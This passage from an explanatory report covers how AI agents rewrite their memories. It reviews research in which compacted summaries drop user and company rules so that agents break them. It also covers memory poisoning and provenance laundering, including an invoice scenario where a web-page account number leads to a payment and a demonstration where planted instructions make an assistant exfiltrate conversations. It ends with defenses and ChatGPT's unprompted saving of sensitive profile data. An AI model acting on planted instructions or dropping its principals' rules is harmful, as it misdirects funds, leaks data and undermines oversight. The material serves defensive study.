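| Qwen | Time | 7.0 | 91.1 |
| Qwen | Status | 12.0 | 92.6 |

The increase in Gemma's timing errors is equivalent to losing at least a quarter of the remaining correct notes in each round, far more than the 1% in the simple model. Liu and Zhao caution that the trends are descriptive. The set of notes, the writing settings and the number of cited passages all varied between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. The models tested were also open models with about 30 billion parameters, much weaker than those that run Claude's dreaming.

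*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) worked a fixed list of 20 project requirements into an 88-turn conversation, then compacted the conversation three times. Starting from a fixed list makes the losses easier to interpret. On average over five runs, the model still had 46% of the requirements right and had lost 53%. At a constant rate, that would mean losing about 23% of the remaining requirements in each round. The lost requirements included a client's veto of the database program Redis and the choice of a server region to comply with European privacy law.

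Every requirement in this test differed from what a model would normally choose, such as Python 3.11 instead of 3.12. When the model lost a requirement, it used the usual choice without expressing uncertainty. A developer reading the code might see nothing wrong, because the usual choice is reasonable for most projects.

Software can lose a fact by truncating a summary, even when the model copies the fact correctly. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traced a user's favorite skincare brand through 50 sessions, with GPT-6 Luna rewriting a running summary. After session 8, the brand was at word 136 of 340. After session 30, it was at word 1,164 of 1,255. The next five rewrites each exceeded the length limit, and the system cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each. These cuts removed the brand. By session 50, the summary's only line about skincare concerned the user's niece.

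The fact survived 30 sessions and was lost within the next five, a very different pattern from a steady 1% risk. A month-long trial with daily sessions would have missed the problem. A more accurate model would have prevented the loss only if it also wrote a shorter summary or put the important lines first.

Studies of task performance are harder to interpret, because notes can become less useful by becoming vague without becoming false. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found that agents completed fewer tasks after many rounds of distillation, but this doesn't show that their notes had become false.

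### Lost safety instructions

The most careful experiments on lost instructions involve compaction within a session. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) built nine scenarios in which an agent receives a rule, works through a long series of harmless tasks, and then gets a request it can't fulfill without breaking the rule. In one, the agent must never email anyone outside the company, and a user later asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule, so the result didn't depend on grading by another model.

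Chen tested whether seven models would follow a rule before and after compaction, with 27 trials per model in each condition. No model broke the rule while it was in the context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of trials overall. GLM-5.1 never did, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each did in 59% of trials. When DeepSeek had never been given the rule, it carried out the same request in only 37% of trials. Its rate may have been higher after compaction because the summary presented the forbidden request as a normal part of the work.

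Agents broke the rule because the summaries dropped it. Across 81 compacted sessions, they broke it in none of the 18 where the summary kept the rule and in 40% of the 63 where the summary dropped it. When Chen edited GLM's summaries to remove the rule, agents broke it in 60% of trials, and restoring it reduced violations to zero. Agents with a long context that still contained the rule did not break it.

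Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. With summaries by GLM, agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of trials, whichever model was acting. With summaries by DeepSeek or Claude Sonnet 4.6, they broke them in 33% to 93%. This matters for systems with a separate memory manager, because even a careful working agent can't obey a rule that the manager has removed.

Violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms rose by 6. Models learn in training to refuse a request for someone's Social Security number, but they can follow a company's spending limit only if it is in the context. As Chen reduced the limit on summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

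These results probably overstate the risk from a nightly job with plenty of room for notes and access to transcripts, because Chen deliberately used tight limits. But a consolidating model also has to decide whether an old rule is still worth the space, and it may do so every night.

Ordinary tests can miss the problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) forced compaction at points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens in models with million-token contexts, and the models' task scores barely changed. On the programming test ProgramBench, however, the models dropped more rules as compactions accumulated. In real coding sessions, compaction was six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work or what to leave alone as to drop descriptions of what to build. A program can pass all its tests even if the agent edited a folder the user had told it not to touch.

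*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studied restrictions that users add to a request, using 750 test cases for each compaction method. In one example, the summary dropped the restriction and redefined the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. To prevent this, the researchers extract such restrictions and store them separately from the summary. Chen's version, constraint pinning, reinserts the exact rule after every compaction. It used about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations in the main experiment. Both remedies depend on a person or model recognizing that a sentence is a rule.

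### Can a model catch the errors?

Liu and Zhao found that checking a new note against its cited sources often fails as a safeguard. They collected 400 notes from two benchmarks and had two models independently judge whether the conversations supported each one. Disagreements were reviewed further, and a human check confirmed 96% of the labels in a sample. Of the 391 notes with a clear result, 313 were supported and 78 were not.

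They then had three models decide which of the 391 notes to admit to memory. The models admitted between 59% and nearly 90% of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and the method.

The checkers kept more correct notes when they were given more of the conversation. Many correct notes cited only part of their evidence, and Gemma initially accepted 58% of these. With up to 12 more passages from earlier conversations, it accepted 95.5%, but the share of unsupported notes it accepted also rose, from 67% to 77%.

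More detailed checking caused a different problem by making some models reject correct notes. For notes known to be correct, the researchers gave the checker four more true statements to verify. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and that of Llama, the third model, fell from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's barely changed. Each extra check gave the model another chance to wrongly reject a true statement, so a strict checker could delete a good part of an agent's memory.

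The hardest errors to catch were false connections between true facts from different conversations. With an ordinary check, Qwen detected only 8.6% of these invalid notes. In a related test, models accepted between 65% and 88% of invalid notes, but 10% or less when the plausible facts were replaced with irrelevant ones. The models were evidently responding to the presence of true facts without establishing that the facts were connected.

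This is awkward for background consolidation, whose main purpose is to connect facts from different sessions. A checker could use the transcripts to confirm the 60-second pattern in Anthropic's demonstration. But the job also produced an explanation, that failed requests might be making the problem worse, and if a later rewrite dropped the word "might", a checker like those in this experiment could easily approve the result. Stronger models may do much better, but a developer would need to test them on false connections as well as false facts.

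### When consolidation repairs a belief

The Pokémon experiment is the best counterexample to the idea that rewriting only makes memory worse. Claude made its mistake about which side of Mt. Moon the building was on during play, not through a consolidation job, and the false note then affected how it interpreted new evidence. When it fell off the ledge, it blamed its route instead of questioning the building's position.

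机器之心 reports that Claude, when using the false note, ended up retreating to the town before the mountain for healing and supplies, and that only the run with the corrected note got past the mountain. Leaving the original note unchanged would have preserved the error that kept Claude stuck.

This is only one case, in a game whose map never changes. To measure how often dreaming repairs a belief and how many correct notes it damages, researchers would have to run it on a store of mostly correct notes to which they had added many known errors.

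The contract experiment shows how much the result can depend on the instructions. The brief based on the shared table that agents had overwritten covered 41 of 57 facts (72%). Coverage rose after Claude revised the instructions.

The new instructions kept agents from overwriting one another and spared them from paraphrasing the terms, which removed two sources of error. But Anthropic could identify what was missing because it had a list of 57 facts to check against. A company consolidating its own contracts usually has no such list, and a brief that omits 16 facts can read as smoothly as a complete one.

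An agent that never rewrites its notes can also hold wrong beliefs. Bronsdon cites the experiment in which an agent that only added notes did worse than one with no memory once the facts had changed. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) found a similar problem even when the search could not fail. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received all the relevant evidence for 306 questions but got 36 wrong, and the judges agreed that in 16 of those cases it had failed to identify the current value. A consolidation job could determine the current value in advance, but if it chose the wrong one, every later answer that relied on it would be wrong too.

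### "You went to Singapore"

In OpenAI's example of a useful update, dreaming changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip should have ended.

If the user canceled the trip, the new sentence replaces an accurate record of a plan with a false statement. Liu and Zhao counted this kind of status error. OpenAI's other example, a birthday party planned for next Saturday, has the same problem, because the date will pass whether or not the party takes place.

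Whether the mistake matters depends on what the user asks next. To suggest takeout for tonight, ChatGPT only needs the fact that the user isn't in Singapore now, and the mistake doesn't change that. But if the user asks for help with a visa form that requires a list of countries visited in the past year, ChatGPT might wrongly include Singapore.

The next job can correct this only if a transcript mentions the cancellation. It would find a message telling ChatGPT that the conference had moved online, but not a phone call to the airline. The safest wording would be "Planned to visit Singapore in July 2026; trip not confirmed". That works just as well for the takeout request, and it would lead a careful assistant to ask whether the trip happened before filling in the form.

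OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT responds correctly when the passage of time affects the answer, and reports that dreaming substantially improves performance. But if dreaming rewrites a planned trip as "You went," ChatGPT can still pass this kind of test whenever the right answer depends only on the trip being over. To catch memories of trips that never happened, the test cases would have to include some plans that fell through.

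### Oversight when the notes keep changing

A company tests an agent with a particular set of notes before approving it. After a month of nightly rewriting, the agent may be following different instructions, even though no one has changed the model or its settings. In Chen's experiment, an agent that had reliably refused to send a forbidden email sent it after a single summary.

Stored notes can affect an agent's actions even when they contain no instructions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared how models used software tools when their memories were neutral and when they were biased. Biased memories made 38% to 83% of tool calls worse, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers planted the bias, but a model would have no way to distinguish a biased note written by an attacker from one produced by careless summarizing.

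Companies can reduce the risk by keeping firm rules out of text that a consolidation job may rewrite. Chen gave agents the same rules in different places before compaction. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions and which compaction left intact. They rose by 45 points when the rule was a memory entry and by 50 when it came from the user. But users nearly always state their own rules in conversation. Someone who tells an assistant never to share her address with a relative cannot put that rule in the system message, so the product has to recognize it and protect it from being rewritten.

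A company could also test the new notes after each job by giving the agent a few forbidden requests in an isolated copy of its working environment, and adopt them only if the agent refuses every request. Chen's scenarios suggest that this would take little work, since software can check whether the agent tried to email an outsider or spend above its limit. The test covers only the rules someone thought to include, so it would work better for a company's spending limit than for the hundreds of small requests users make in passing.

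Some failures will still get through, and investigators will need to know which notes the agent was using. If a rewrite dropped a rule against outside email, the session's transcript will show only an agent carrying out an ordinary request, and an investigator could easily conclude that nobody had ever given the instruction. Review and rollback help only if the system has kept the old version of the notes and recorded which version each session loaded.

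## Whether merging memories hides where they came from

Rewriting a memory can preserve a claim word for word but lose its provenance, the record of which source it came from. This matters most when an agent is about to act. A user's request is a good reason to pay a bill, but a sentence on an unknown website isn't. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how consolidation can rewrite outside material so that it looks like the user's own history, removing the label that should have limited its influence.

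### One invoice, three sources

Suppose an assistant pays bills for a small company. By November 12, its memory store contains three notes about a supplier:

| Date | Note | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 3 | "Pay Harlow Printing's invoices when they arrive." | The user |
| November 10 | "Harlow Printing invoice: $480, due December 1." | The accounting software |
| November 12 | "Harlow Printing's bank account is now 7731." | An unknown web page, which the assistant read while looking up Harlow's opening hours |

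That night, a consolidation job merges them into one note in the assistant's own voice: "Pay Harlow Printing's invoices to account 7731 when they arrive. Next payment: $480, due December 1."

Every part of this note matches a source, so an accuracy check would probably approve it. But the user's instruction now includes a bank account that the user never mentioned. On December 1, the agent loads the note in a new session and sends $480 to account 7731.

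The label showing that the claim came from a web page can disappear as early as November 12, when the assistant saves the claim. A store that records only who wrote each note will list the assistant as the writer. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) simulated a store that used digital signatures to verify each note's writer. It stopped one of three kinds of attack. It failed when the agent itself had summarized the planted text, because the agent's signature on the summary was genuine.

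In the Harlow example, the store does record each note's real source until the merge. Three notes with three sources then become one note, and if the store has room for only one source per note, at least two of the sources are lost. Ordinary programming decisions can cause the same loss. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system whose merging step rebuilt each note's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including a tag that another team relied on.

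Even when a merged note keeps its source label, the agent won't see the label in the next session if it loads only the note's text, as the working agent does in *Auto-Dreamer*.

An agent may ignore a memory's source even when the source is visible. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had five models decide whether to grant access requests from Alice, a fictional employee whom a memory entry falsely described as an administrator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 81% of requests when the entry stated this as plain fact, and just as many when the entry attributed the claim to a user or, falsely, to an official system of record. It granted none when the entry described her as "probably" an administrator. Attributing the claim to a user made little or no difference to three of the other four models. The note about Harlow is written throughout in the confident voice that these agents responded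 to.

### Why background jobs add to the risk

If the assistant had proposed the payment on November 12, the user might have asked where the account number came from, but the user isn't there to ask when a job runs at night.

The job also reads many sources together. Each transcript may contain user messages, tool results and web text, and it gets harder to describe where a note came from as more sources contribute to it.

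By the time the payment goes out, the web page may no longer exist, and the session that makes the payment has no record of visiting it. Where agents share a memory block, the agent that pays may not be the one that read the page. A planted note can still work after a delay. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) reports that undefended agents carried out the planted action 51% to 61% of the time, with zero to eight other sessions between the planting and the action.

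A job that can read the transcripts could still trace the account number to its source. Whether it records that source depends largely on whether the developer has instructed it to and given it a place to do so.

### Planted claims that survived a rewrite

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) that a summary can carry planted text from one session to the next. The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents. At the end of each session, a language model summarized the conversation, and later sessions received the summary as part of their instructions.

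In the demonstration, a user gave the assistant a link to a web page that contained hidden instructions. The assistant answered normally, but the instructions ended up in the summary. In later sessions, the assistant silently sent the user's conversations to an outside server.

This shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. The researchers had also left Amazon's filter for such attacks turned off, and Amazon said the filter provides effective protection.

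Xu and colleagues measured how often rewriting hides a source. They had six small language models write memories from simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that contained planted material. Between 96% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something like a confirmation.

Far fewer of these memories led to immediate harm. With one model, 99% of the memories no longer showed that they came from a low-trust source, but only 8% of the attacks produced an unauthorized action. A test that counts only harmful actions would make this memory store look fairly safe, even though later tasks could still use the mislabeled memories.

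Louck ran a similar attack on agents that used Mem0. Mem0 rewrote the planted material before storing it, but undefended agents still acted on it in half of the 96 trials.

Whether a summary hides where its contents came from can depend more on the software around the model than on the model itself. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compares how nine coding agents summarize a long session, a step called compaction. Five of them turned the conversation into plain text first, and their summaries made a planted approval look like the user's own 87% to 100% of the time. The other four kept the speaker of each message as separate data, and their summaries never made this mistake. They often included the planted text too, but attributed it to a document. Compaction happens within a session, but developers face the same choice of format when they build a consolidation job that reads transcripts.

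Memories can also lose their sources without an attack. Kwon gave Mem0 and another product, LangMem, a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion. Both stored the promotion as an established fact every time, while a store that kept the original messages never did. A third product, Zep, kept the original message, but the facts it extracted left out the attribution for all 12 fictional people in the test. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites other work in which models writing memories recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even in runs with no attacker.

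These studies measured rewriting directly, but mostly on small amounts of material at a time. None tested OpenAI's or Anthropic's dreaming, or a job that combines dozens of real sessions. Xu and colleagues used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the prompt that produced the laundered memories had no instruction to track sources. Neither their tests nor Louck's covered memory shared between agents. A nightly job could plausibly spread a planted claim through a company's agents, but these studies haven't measured how often that would happen.

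### Labels that software enforces

The most direct defense is to label each claim instead of each note. The merged note would read: "Pay Harlow Printing's invoices when they arrive (user, November 3), to account 7731 (web page, November 12)." This keeps the information the agent needs, but the agent may not use it.

Kwon added a warning that Alice's status was unverified. With memories stored by Mem0, the warning reduced wrongful approvals from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrongful approvals, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

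Xu and colleagues instead have software check the label before the agent acts. The software assigns each memory one of six trust levels according to how the information arrived. From lowest to highest, these are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The language model can write anything in the note, but it can't change the level. The agent can read something on the basis of external information alone, but a payment requires a recorded confirmation from the user. In the Harlow case, the software would find no confirmation for account 7731 and stop the payment.

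In their tests, labels and checks worked only in combination:

- When one model wrote memories without tracking sources, 87% of attacks succeeded. Filtering those memories afterward made no difference, because the sources were already gone.
- With readable labels but no check before actions, 97% succeeded.
- With the check but no reliable labels, none succeeded, but the software also blocked every legitimate action.
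- With both, no attack succeeded and the legitimate actions went through.

These results depend on correct labels. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded. When 20% of the labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81%.

A developer could instead scan notes for suspicious content, which requires no labels, but the note about Harlow reads like any other payment instruction. Louck had language models score memories for signs of malice and tried a range of cutoffs. The only cutoff that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. Of the tested cutoffs that allowed every legitimate action, the strictest let through 26% of the attacks.

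Software changes must also preserve the labels. After the failure described in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, the developers added an automated test that fails if merging loses these fields. The merging step also reports the total number of supporting examples before and after, and copies over any lesson the model left out.

If a system has already lost its source labels, it can recover some by comparing the new text with the user's actual messages. Dabirsiaghi's version of this check caught 77% of laundered claims and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. For the Harlow note, the comparison should show that the user never mentioned account 7731.

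### As trusted as the least trusted source

A merged claim may have several sources, so the software needs a rule for combining their labels. In 1977, K. J. Biba of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organization, set out a model for protecting the integrity of data in secure computer systems. One of its principles is that low-integrity input must not raise the trust level of anything made from it. Xu and colleagues apply this to each claim *q* in a memory:

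authority(*q*) ≤ min { authority(*o*) : *o* supports *q* }

Here *o* is an original observation, such as a message or a web page. No matter how a model rewords a claim, the claim can have no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the system records a specific event that raises that authority, such as the user's confirmation.

Applying the rule to the whole Harlow note would protect the company's money but make the note almost useless. The rule would restrict the user's instruction to pay and the amount from the accounting software, just because the note also draws on a web page. Applying the rule to each claim separately restricts only the account number. The assistant still knows that it should pay Harlow $480 by December 1, but it has to ask where to send the money.

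The confirmation must be just as narrow. If the user approves account 7731 for Harlow, that shouldn't make the web page's other claims trustworthy, or authorize payments to the same account for another supplier. Xu and colleagues tie each confirmation to a user, a target and a type of action, and allow limits on time or amount.

Applying the rule to each claim requires matching the claim to its sources. An account number is easy to match because it stays the same through a rewrite. A vague claim such as "Harlow prefers prompt payment" is much harder, since a model could have inferred it from the invoice, the web page or both. When a match is ambiguous, Xu and colleagues' software keeps all the possible sources and uses the least trusted.

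### When everything becomes untrusted

The main difficulty with the rule is that distrust spreads each time notes are merged. Suppose one in ten original notes comes from an untrusted source, and each merged note combines five others. If the whole note takes the lowest label and the sources are independent, the share of notes that remain trusted after *k* rounds is:

0.9^(5ᵏ)

That is 59% after one round, 7% after two and almost zero after three. If the software also treats every new note as derived from everything the job read, one web page anywhere in 100 transcripts makes all the output untrusted on the first night. The assistant would then have to ask before every payment, and its user would probably start approving payments without checking them.

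Ouyang and Hou simulated 13 legitimate actions that involved both trusted and untrusted material. The system completed none of them under a rule that treated the whole context as untrusted. It completed nine under a rule that checked the source of each value, and this rule also blocked all 13 values supplied by the attacker. When a trusted document contained the correct value, the system could substitute it for the bad one. For example, if the invoice in the accounting software lists Harlow's bank account, the assistant could pay that account and ignore the web page.

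Another way to limit the spread is to ignore sources that had little influence on a note. Ouyang and Hou link each new note *c* to its parents, the notes or documents that the model had in its context while writing it. A second model can estimate each parent's influence, *w*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new note then takes the worst label among the parents whose influence exceeds a threshold, *τ*:

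label(*c*) = max { label(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so the highest label is the least trusted. If no parent's label exceeds the threshold, the note defaults to trusted.

This creates the opposite problem, because repeated rewrites can remove a label. In one simulation, the estimated influence started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewrite. The simulation dropped the external label once the estimate fell below 0.3, so the label was gone by the fifth rewrite, when the estimate was 0.22. A nightly job could therefore turn the web page's account number into a trusted fact in less than a week, with the number itself unchanged. The influence scores were preset, so the simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't show how quickly real systems lose labels.

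A lower threshold makes labels last longer but spreads distrust to more notes. It doesn't help if the job fails to record a parent, because the software can't pass on a label from an unrecorded source. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on notes without recorded parents. It stopped this kind of attack but also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

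### Separate stores and links to transcripts

A developer can also keep information from the web and the user's instructions in separate memory stores. The November 12 note would then be in a different store from the instruction to pay Harlow. Claude's dreaming works on one memory store at a time, so it wouldn't merge the two.

The transcripts are a weak point in this arrangement because Claude's dreaming reads them along with the store. The November 12 transcript includes the text of the web page, so a job working on the user's store could copy the account number from it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove web content from the transcripts or make the job label it. The assistant could also combine the two stores itself if a later session loads both, so payments would still need a check.

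Blocking the agent from using any stored memory would be safer but too restrictive. In Ouyang and Hou's simulation, doing so stopped all three kinds of attack, but the agent also failed all four ordinary tasks.

Links to transcripts preserve more information than labels do. However, a link from the Harlow note to the November 12 session isn't precise enough, because that session contains the user's own messages as well as the web page. The link should lead to the exact passage that supplied the account number. Even then, it will prevent the payment only if the agent or the software has to open it first. If neither does, it will mainly help an investigator find out later why the money went to the wrong account.

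### Corroboration before promotion

A system that can only lower trust levels will eventually block useful information. Harlow might really have changed banks and announced it first on its website. The system needs a safe way to raise a claim's trust level.

Louck requires either a new authorization from the user for that particular action or agreement from at least two independent trusted sources. For a bank account, these could be the company's supplier records and confirmation from the bank. Ten websites that repeat the same number would not count, because none of them is a trusted source.

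With this rule, planted memories caused no unauthorized actions in any of Louck's main tests, including the one with Mem0. When Louck removed the option of promoting claims, the defense was just as secure, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%. Like Xu and colleagues' system, the defense depends on correct labels. It also covers only actions, so an untrusted memory can still influence what an agent tells its user.

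Kwon's results suggest that even one good outside source can help a lot. When three models could check Alice's status in a reliable directory, they made no wrongful approvals and handled legitimate requests correctly. But Kwon designed the directory to be reliable, and real company records can be wrong.

It can be hard to tell whether two sources are independent. Suppose the assistant copies account 7731 from the web page into the supplier records. A later session looks up Harlow there and finds a number that seems to come from the company's own software. To prevent this mistake, Louck's system gives a tool's output the lowest trust level of anything the agent put into that tool.

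Two trusted sources may also get their information from the same place. When an attacker controlled two such sources in Louck's tests, a simple count of sources let 67% of attacks succeed, while a system that detected the connection and counted the two as one stopped every attack. If the supplier records and an address book both import their details from the same file, the assistant should not count them as two confirmations of Harlow's account.

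## What assistants record about their users, and who can correct it

Consumer assistants keep much of their users' personal information in user profiles, which a model synthesizes from many conversations. If an assistant has the wrong bank account for a supplier, someone can check the company's records, but the user is usually the best person to notice a mistake about their own diet or health. They can do so only if the product shows what it has stored.

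### From a list to a profile

ChatGPT's original memory system, saved memories, was a list of separate items that users could search, change or delete. In April 2025, ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats through a process called dreaming. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025), free users got a lighter version that June, which recalled only recent chats. Users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland saw a prompt before the feature was activated. Elsewhere, it came on automatically for anyone who already had memory turned on.

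The system that OpenAI released in June 2026 writes connected prose instead of a list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a profile that ChatGPT updates in the background, with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. On a page called the memory summary, users can read an overview, add information, correct a passage or tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when.

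The profile can draw on more than conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, stored files, content from connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions (standing directions from the user) as sources. The available sources depend on the user's plan and region. If a subscriber connects Gmail, ChatGPT could refer to a hotel booking that never came up in a chat.

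ChatGPT keeps some conversations out of the user's profile. Temporary chats don't create or update memories unless the user saves them as regular chats. Messages sent while a chat is locked aren't used to personalize other chats, but if the user permanently unlocks it, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation. A project can also have its own memory, which keeps its conversations separate from the rest.

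### Who wrote the saved memories

Even in the old list of saved memories, ChatGPT rather than the user created most entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the United States. Claude and Gemini also remember details across conversations, but the researchers chose ChatGPT because it is the most widely used assistant and had memory first. The participants obtained their data under European data protection law and donated it. The researchers then traced each memory to the message that triggered it.

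ChatGPT saved 96% of the memories unprompted, and only 84, or 4%, followed an explicit request. OpenAI did tell users in its documentation that this could happen, but the result fits poorly with the company's later account of saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something.

The 96% may be somewhat too high. The researchers searched for requests using terms such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so they would have missed requests worded differently. All the terms they list are English, but 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Unless the full search included other languages, the researchers would have counted a memory requested in Italian as one ChatGPT saved without being asked.

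OpenAI had also said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. The researchers had GPT-4o label the memories using definitions from European law, and it put 7% in the specially protected categories, which include health and religion. Health information was the most common kind, and 35% of participants had some in their saved memories. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human labelers only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories.

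Fifty-two percent of the memories contained something about the user's state of mind. Some were intimate, such as a note that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, but the category also covers ordinary goals and preferences. Nearly three-quarters of the memories in this category recorded a desire. Emotions appeared in about one in 14 of all memories.

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had said. That figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because it measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, and a long history will contain most common words. The comparison text also included earlier memories, so if ChatGPT repeated its own mistake, the repetition would count as grounded. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

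In their other, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else.

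The study covers only memories saved during conversations, and its method would be hard to apply to dreaming. A particular message triggers each saved memory, but a sentence in a synthesized profile may draw on 20 chats, an email and an earlier version of the profile. A researcher would need all of these to judge whether the sentence was fair.

The researchers also tested Attribution Shield, a program that keeps sensitive details out of memory by rewriting a message so that it no longer describes the sender. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In tests with models that imitate ChatGPT's memory, more than 94% of the rewritten messages prevented the sensitive information from being attributed to the user. The protection would probably be weaker against a process that reads many chats together, because five general questions about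 quitting cannabis are fairly strong evidence that the user is trying to quit.

### Letting software do the upkeep

OpenAI's reason for replacing the list of saved memories is that users didn't maintain it. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company as saying that these memories often went stale and that users had to update them by hand. Memories could also conflict, as with "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Both statements may have been true when the user made them, but a suitable workout plan now depends on the injury having come later and on whether it has healed.

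The argument is persuasive for most users. In Dash and colleagues' sample, 65 people had saved memories, averaging about 32 each, but only 25 of them had ever asked the assistant to save one. People who rarely ask an assistant to remember anything are unlikely to open its settings every month and review 32 memories.

OpenAI compared its three systems on recalling facts about a user, following the user's preferences, and giving answers that depend on the passage of time. The table shows the percentage of successful answers.

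| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| Following preferences | 31.4 | 55.3 | 71.3 |
| Staying current | 9.4 | 52.2 | 75.1 |

Together, The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* report every figure except the 9.4%. The 9.4% comes from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, a much weaker source, and is unconfirmed. It is plausible, since a list that nobody edits will nearly always be wrong about what has changed. If it is right, the first version of dreaming was a larger improvement in staying current than the 2026 system was.

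OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of test questions or the grading rules, and it doesn't state whether the same model answered for all three systems. If each system ran with the ChatGPT model of its year, better models could account for part of the improvement. The comparison also covers only the memory feature for Plus and Pro subscribers, so free users may get different results.

The Singapore example showed that ChatGPT can pass such tests with a false statement in its memory. As OpenAI describes them, the tests also don't count details the user would rather ChatGPT hadn't kept. A system could score well on all three and still be hard to correct.

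### How much of the profile users can see

OpenAI describes the memory summary as a high-level view that may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or derived from sources that aren't displayed individually. Two weeks after the launch, Caswell (2026) made this the main warning to readers in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. OpenAI doesn't define "unsuitable". If the word covers sensitive subjects, the summary could omit the details that a user would most want to check.

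Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, but the model again chooses what to include, so a missing detail may still be in memory. Another way is to check the sources listed below a personalized answer, a feature OpenAI introduced in May 2026. These may include a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email, and the user can often correct or delete the item from there. However, OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. The list also appears only after ChatGPT has used the information, so a colleague viewing the user's shared screen may already have seen it.

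Developers can read everything that Claude's dreaming feature writes, but their customers may not be able to. If a shop builds an assistant with this feature, its customers can see what the assistant has recorded about them only if the shop builds a page that shows it.

Some ChatGPT users felt that they lost control when a memory summary replaced saved memories. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune complained that people could no longer see exactly what ChatGPT remembered or manage it item by item. Another user had saved details about inventory, prices and certification for a business, and feared that a summary might reduce them to "the user works in jewelry". A third used saved memories as settings, for example to have ChatGPT patch drafts instead of rewriting them, and found that its answers had become more flattering since the change.

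These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how common the problem is. They do identify a real difference between the two designs, since any update to a profile can drop or reword an instruction, while a saved memory keeps its wording until someone changes it.

Users who prefer the old list can switch back to it where the option is available, but they then have to maintain it themselves. They can also put exact rules in custom instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the length limit for these instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for paying users.

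### Whether a correction lasts

Suppose ChatGPT's summary of a user includes the line "Mostly vegetarian, occasionally eats meat." The user highlights it and enters the correction "Vegetarian. The lamb in May was for a guest." ChatGPT updates the summary, but it continues to revise the summary afterward, and the chat about the lamb is still in the user's history.

Whether a correction lasts depends on how the system stores it. If the system keeps the correction as a rule that later updates must follow, the mistake shouldn't return. If it treats the correction as one more piece of evidence, a new chat about cooking a turkey for visitors might outweigh it. If it changes only the text of the summary, the next update could bring the old sentence back. On its help page, OpenAI explains how to enter a correction but not which of these designs ChatGPT uses.

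Outside researchers could test fairly easily whether corrections last. They could set up accounts with misleading remarks in old chats, correct the resulting profiles, continue with ordinary conversations for a few weeks, and then check both the summary and ChatGPT's answers. There seems to be no published test like this. Meanwhile, a user with an important correction could also state it in a regular chat, so that later updates have a newer source to draw on. Deleting the misleading chat would be safer still.

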